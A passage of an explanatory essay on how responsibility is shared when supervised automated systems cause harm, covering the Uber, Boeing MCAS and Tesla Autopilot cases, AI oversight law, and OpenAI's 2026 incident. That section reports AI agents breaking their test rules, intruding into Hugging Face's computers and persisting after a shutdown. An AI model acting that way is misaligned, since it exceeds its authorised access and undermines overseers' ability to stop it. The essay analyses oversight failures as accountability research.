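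Vasquez fits the description only partly. She had a working brake, and in the investigators' view, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She was paid to watch the road, so it is fair to blame her for not doing so. But Uber had good reason to expect that someone who sat for hours in a car that mostly drove itself would stop paying attention. It still had her work alone and turned off a safeguard that did not depend on her. Nobody was punished for those decisions in the criminal case, though she was punished for her part in the crash.

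### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had much less chance to intervene. The aircraft's flight software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS did not learn from data, but Boeing relied on the pilots to supervise it and correct its failures. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

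Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise such a malfunction and react within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The pilots on the two flights also had to deal with several other alarms that the faulty sensor had set off. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of the first flight did not know it existed.

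The aircraft had a stop control, a pair of switches that cut off the electric motor moving the tail. The crew used them on the second flight, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand, and they switched the motor on again. A designer who checked only that the cockpit had a working off switch would have missed this problem.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had misled regulators about MCAS. Prosecutors later accused it of breaking the agreement, but a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 after a new settlement. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In this case the company paid, although some American politicians and commentators had at first blamed the flight crews.

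### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between the driver and the carmaker, Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

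In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, even though the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, supports Tesla in a brief to the appeal court. It makes the serious point that McGee ignored repeated warnings to pay attention. He admitted speeding and reaching for his phone. Tesla has also said that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The foundation adds that Autopilot met industry standards, that Tesla kept improving its safeguards, and that another Florida court rejected punitive damages on similar facts.

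The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. In a 2016 video, later shown to be staged, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A company that presents the human supervisor as a formality has weak grounds for blaming drivers who then fail to supervise the car.

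In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the appeal, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the case as pending. The Chamber has asked the court to throw out the whole award. The Washington Legal Foundation addresses only the $200 million in punitive damages, which the court could remove or reduce while still leaving Tesla responsible for a third of the losses.

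### OpenAI and the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal tests of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had designed the agents and also held the control to stop them. No customer was supervising them.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or decision |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents breaking the rules of their test environment. The work continues. |
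| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff advise that the test does not have to stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 10–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face takes place. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly. |
| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI begins to stop the test runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion. |
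| 23 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running them. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one last copy still active. |

Most of these dates appear in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The entries for 27 June, 7 July and 23 to 29 July come from *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which pieces together a chronology from the company's disclosures. The two accounts seem to disagree about when OpenAI stopped the system because they describe different events. OpenAI began to halt the tests on 19 July, but a copy of a model was still running ten days later. Switching off a system that consists of many copies can take a series of decisions.

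OpenAI acknowledges that "some early signals" should have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know the full extent of what another team had seen in May. The company had also left its monitoring of models' written reasoning off for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

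OpenAI has since made clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the work. In June, somebody needed a reason to stop the test.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the problem to a series of failures by managers rather than to "rogue" agents. They say managers set the agents' goals, loosened the safeguards and kept the tests going after warnings. In their view, investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk "building the company's defense for it". They add that there is no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents.

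The dates support much of this criticism. About six weeks passed between the first warning and the intrusion, while Vasquez had less than six seconds. OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the tests, and stopping them at any time before 10 July would have prevented the harm to Hugging Face. Their understanding of the situation is harder to judge. An alert that looks decisive afterwards may have been one of hundreds that week, and the people who made the decision on 5 July may have acted reasonably on what they knew. That could excuse them as individuals, but it excuses the company much less, because the company decided how its teams shared information and which tests to monitor.

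On 29 September the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. The group accuses the company of unfair business practices and of breaking state law on access to computers, Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. The group wants an order against further unauthorised access that would require OpenAI to change how it develops its models. OpenAI says the lawsuit is without merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

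Lotz also notes that a California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. OpenAI could still argue that it did not foresee the intrusion or did not cause the loss. LASST says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources, though the agents broke into a different company. The court may have to decide whether that diversion gives LASST a right to sue.

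### What the law asks of supervisors and stop buttons

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The Act also mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. (These duties are among those that the EU has postponed until at least December 2027.)

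Htin objects that laws like this require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can intervene. This is a little unfair to Article 14, which requires effective oversight and describes some of what it involves. But the Act does not set the share of failures a supervisor should catch, or require a test with planted failures. A company could therefore train its staff, give them a button and keep good records, and the staff could still miss most of the errors. Htin proposes treating a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in charge without designing the work around what people can do, and requiring a developer to prove that its system is fit for supervision.

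European machinery law requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. A manufacturer cannot justify leaving a blade exposed by putting a stop button beside it. The button must also stop the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and the law exempts machines on which it would not reduce the risk. That exemption matters for driverless cars, because stopping in the fast lane of a motorway can cause a crash.

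Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by protecting the person at the wheel. When an authorised self-driving feature is in control, the "user-in-charge" generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, answers to regulators for the car's driving. The user must stay fit to drive and must take over if the car asks, but the car has to give enough notice and deal safely with a user who does not respond. The immunity ends when the time for taking over runs out. It does not cover matters such as insurance or children's seat belts.

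The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road and so would not qualify as self-driving. Under the Act, a carmaker must take responsibility for the driving if it wants to sell a car whose driver can look away, or to present the car as driving itself. The British government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

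### When a stop control does shift responsibility

Suppose a company's agent prepares to delete 4,000 old customer records. It holds the deletion for 24 hours and tells the manager who approves such requests that twelve of the customers placed orders last week. She reads this, decides she is too busy to look into it, and clicks "approve". She bears most of the responsibility for the twelve lost records, because she knew about the problem, had a day to deal with it, and could have prevented the loss by refusing.

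Now suppose the company has her approve 1,000 of the agent's actions a day. In an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each. If one in 10,000 is harmful, she will see one every ten working days on average, and it will look like the rest. A wrong approval in these conditions is weak evidence that she is careless. Whoever set up her job this way is mainly to blame. That may be her employer, or the designer if the product sends so many requests by default that no customer could check them.

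The manager's position would also be different if she refused the deletion and a director overruled her, because the director would then effectively have the stop control.

A designer can also build a stop that needs no supervisor, such as a rule that suspends an agent when it tries to use a password it was not given. OpenAI says it wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic. An automatic stop does not depend on a person paying attention, but if it fails, the designer has nobody else to blame.

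Users sometimes defeat a stop control on purpose. Some Tesla owners have hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would detect a hand there and stop reminding them to pay attention. A driver who does this has removed a safeguard and bears most of the responsibility for a crash that it would have prevented. But once the carmaker learns that the trick is common, it can no longer treat the reminder as proof that somebody is watching the road, and it may have to install a camera that checks where the driver is looking.
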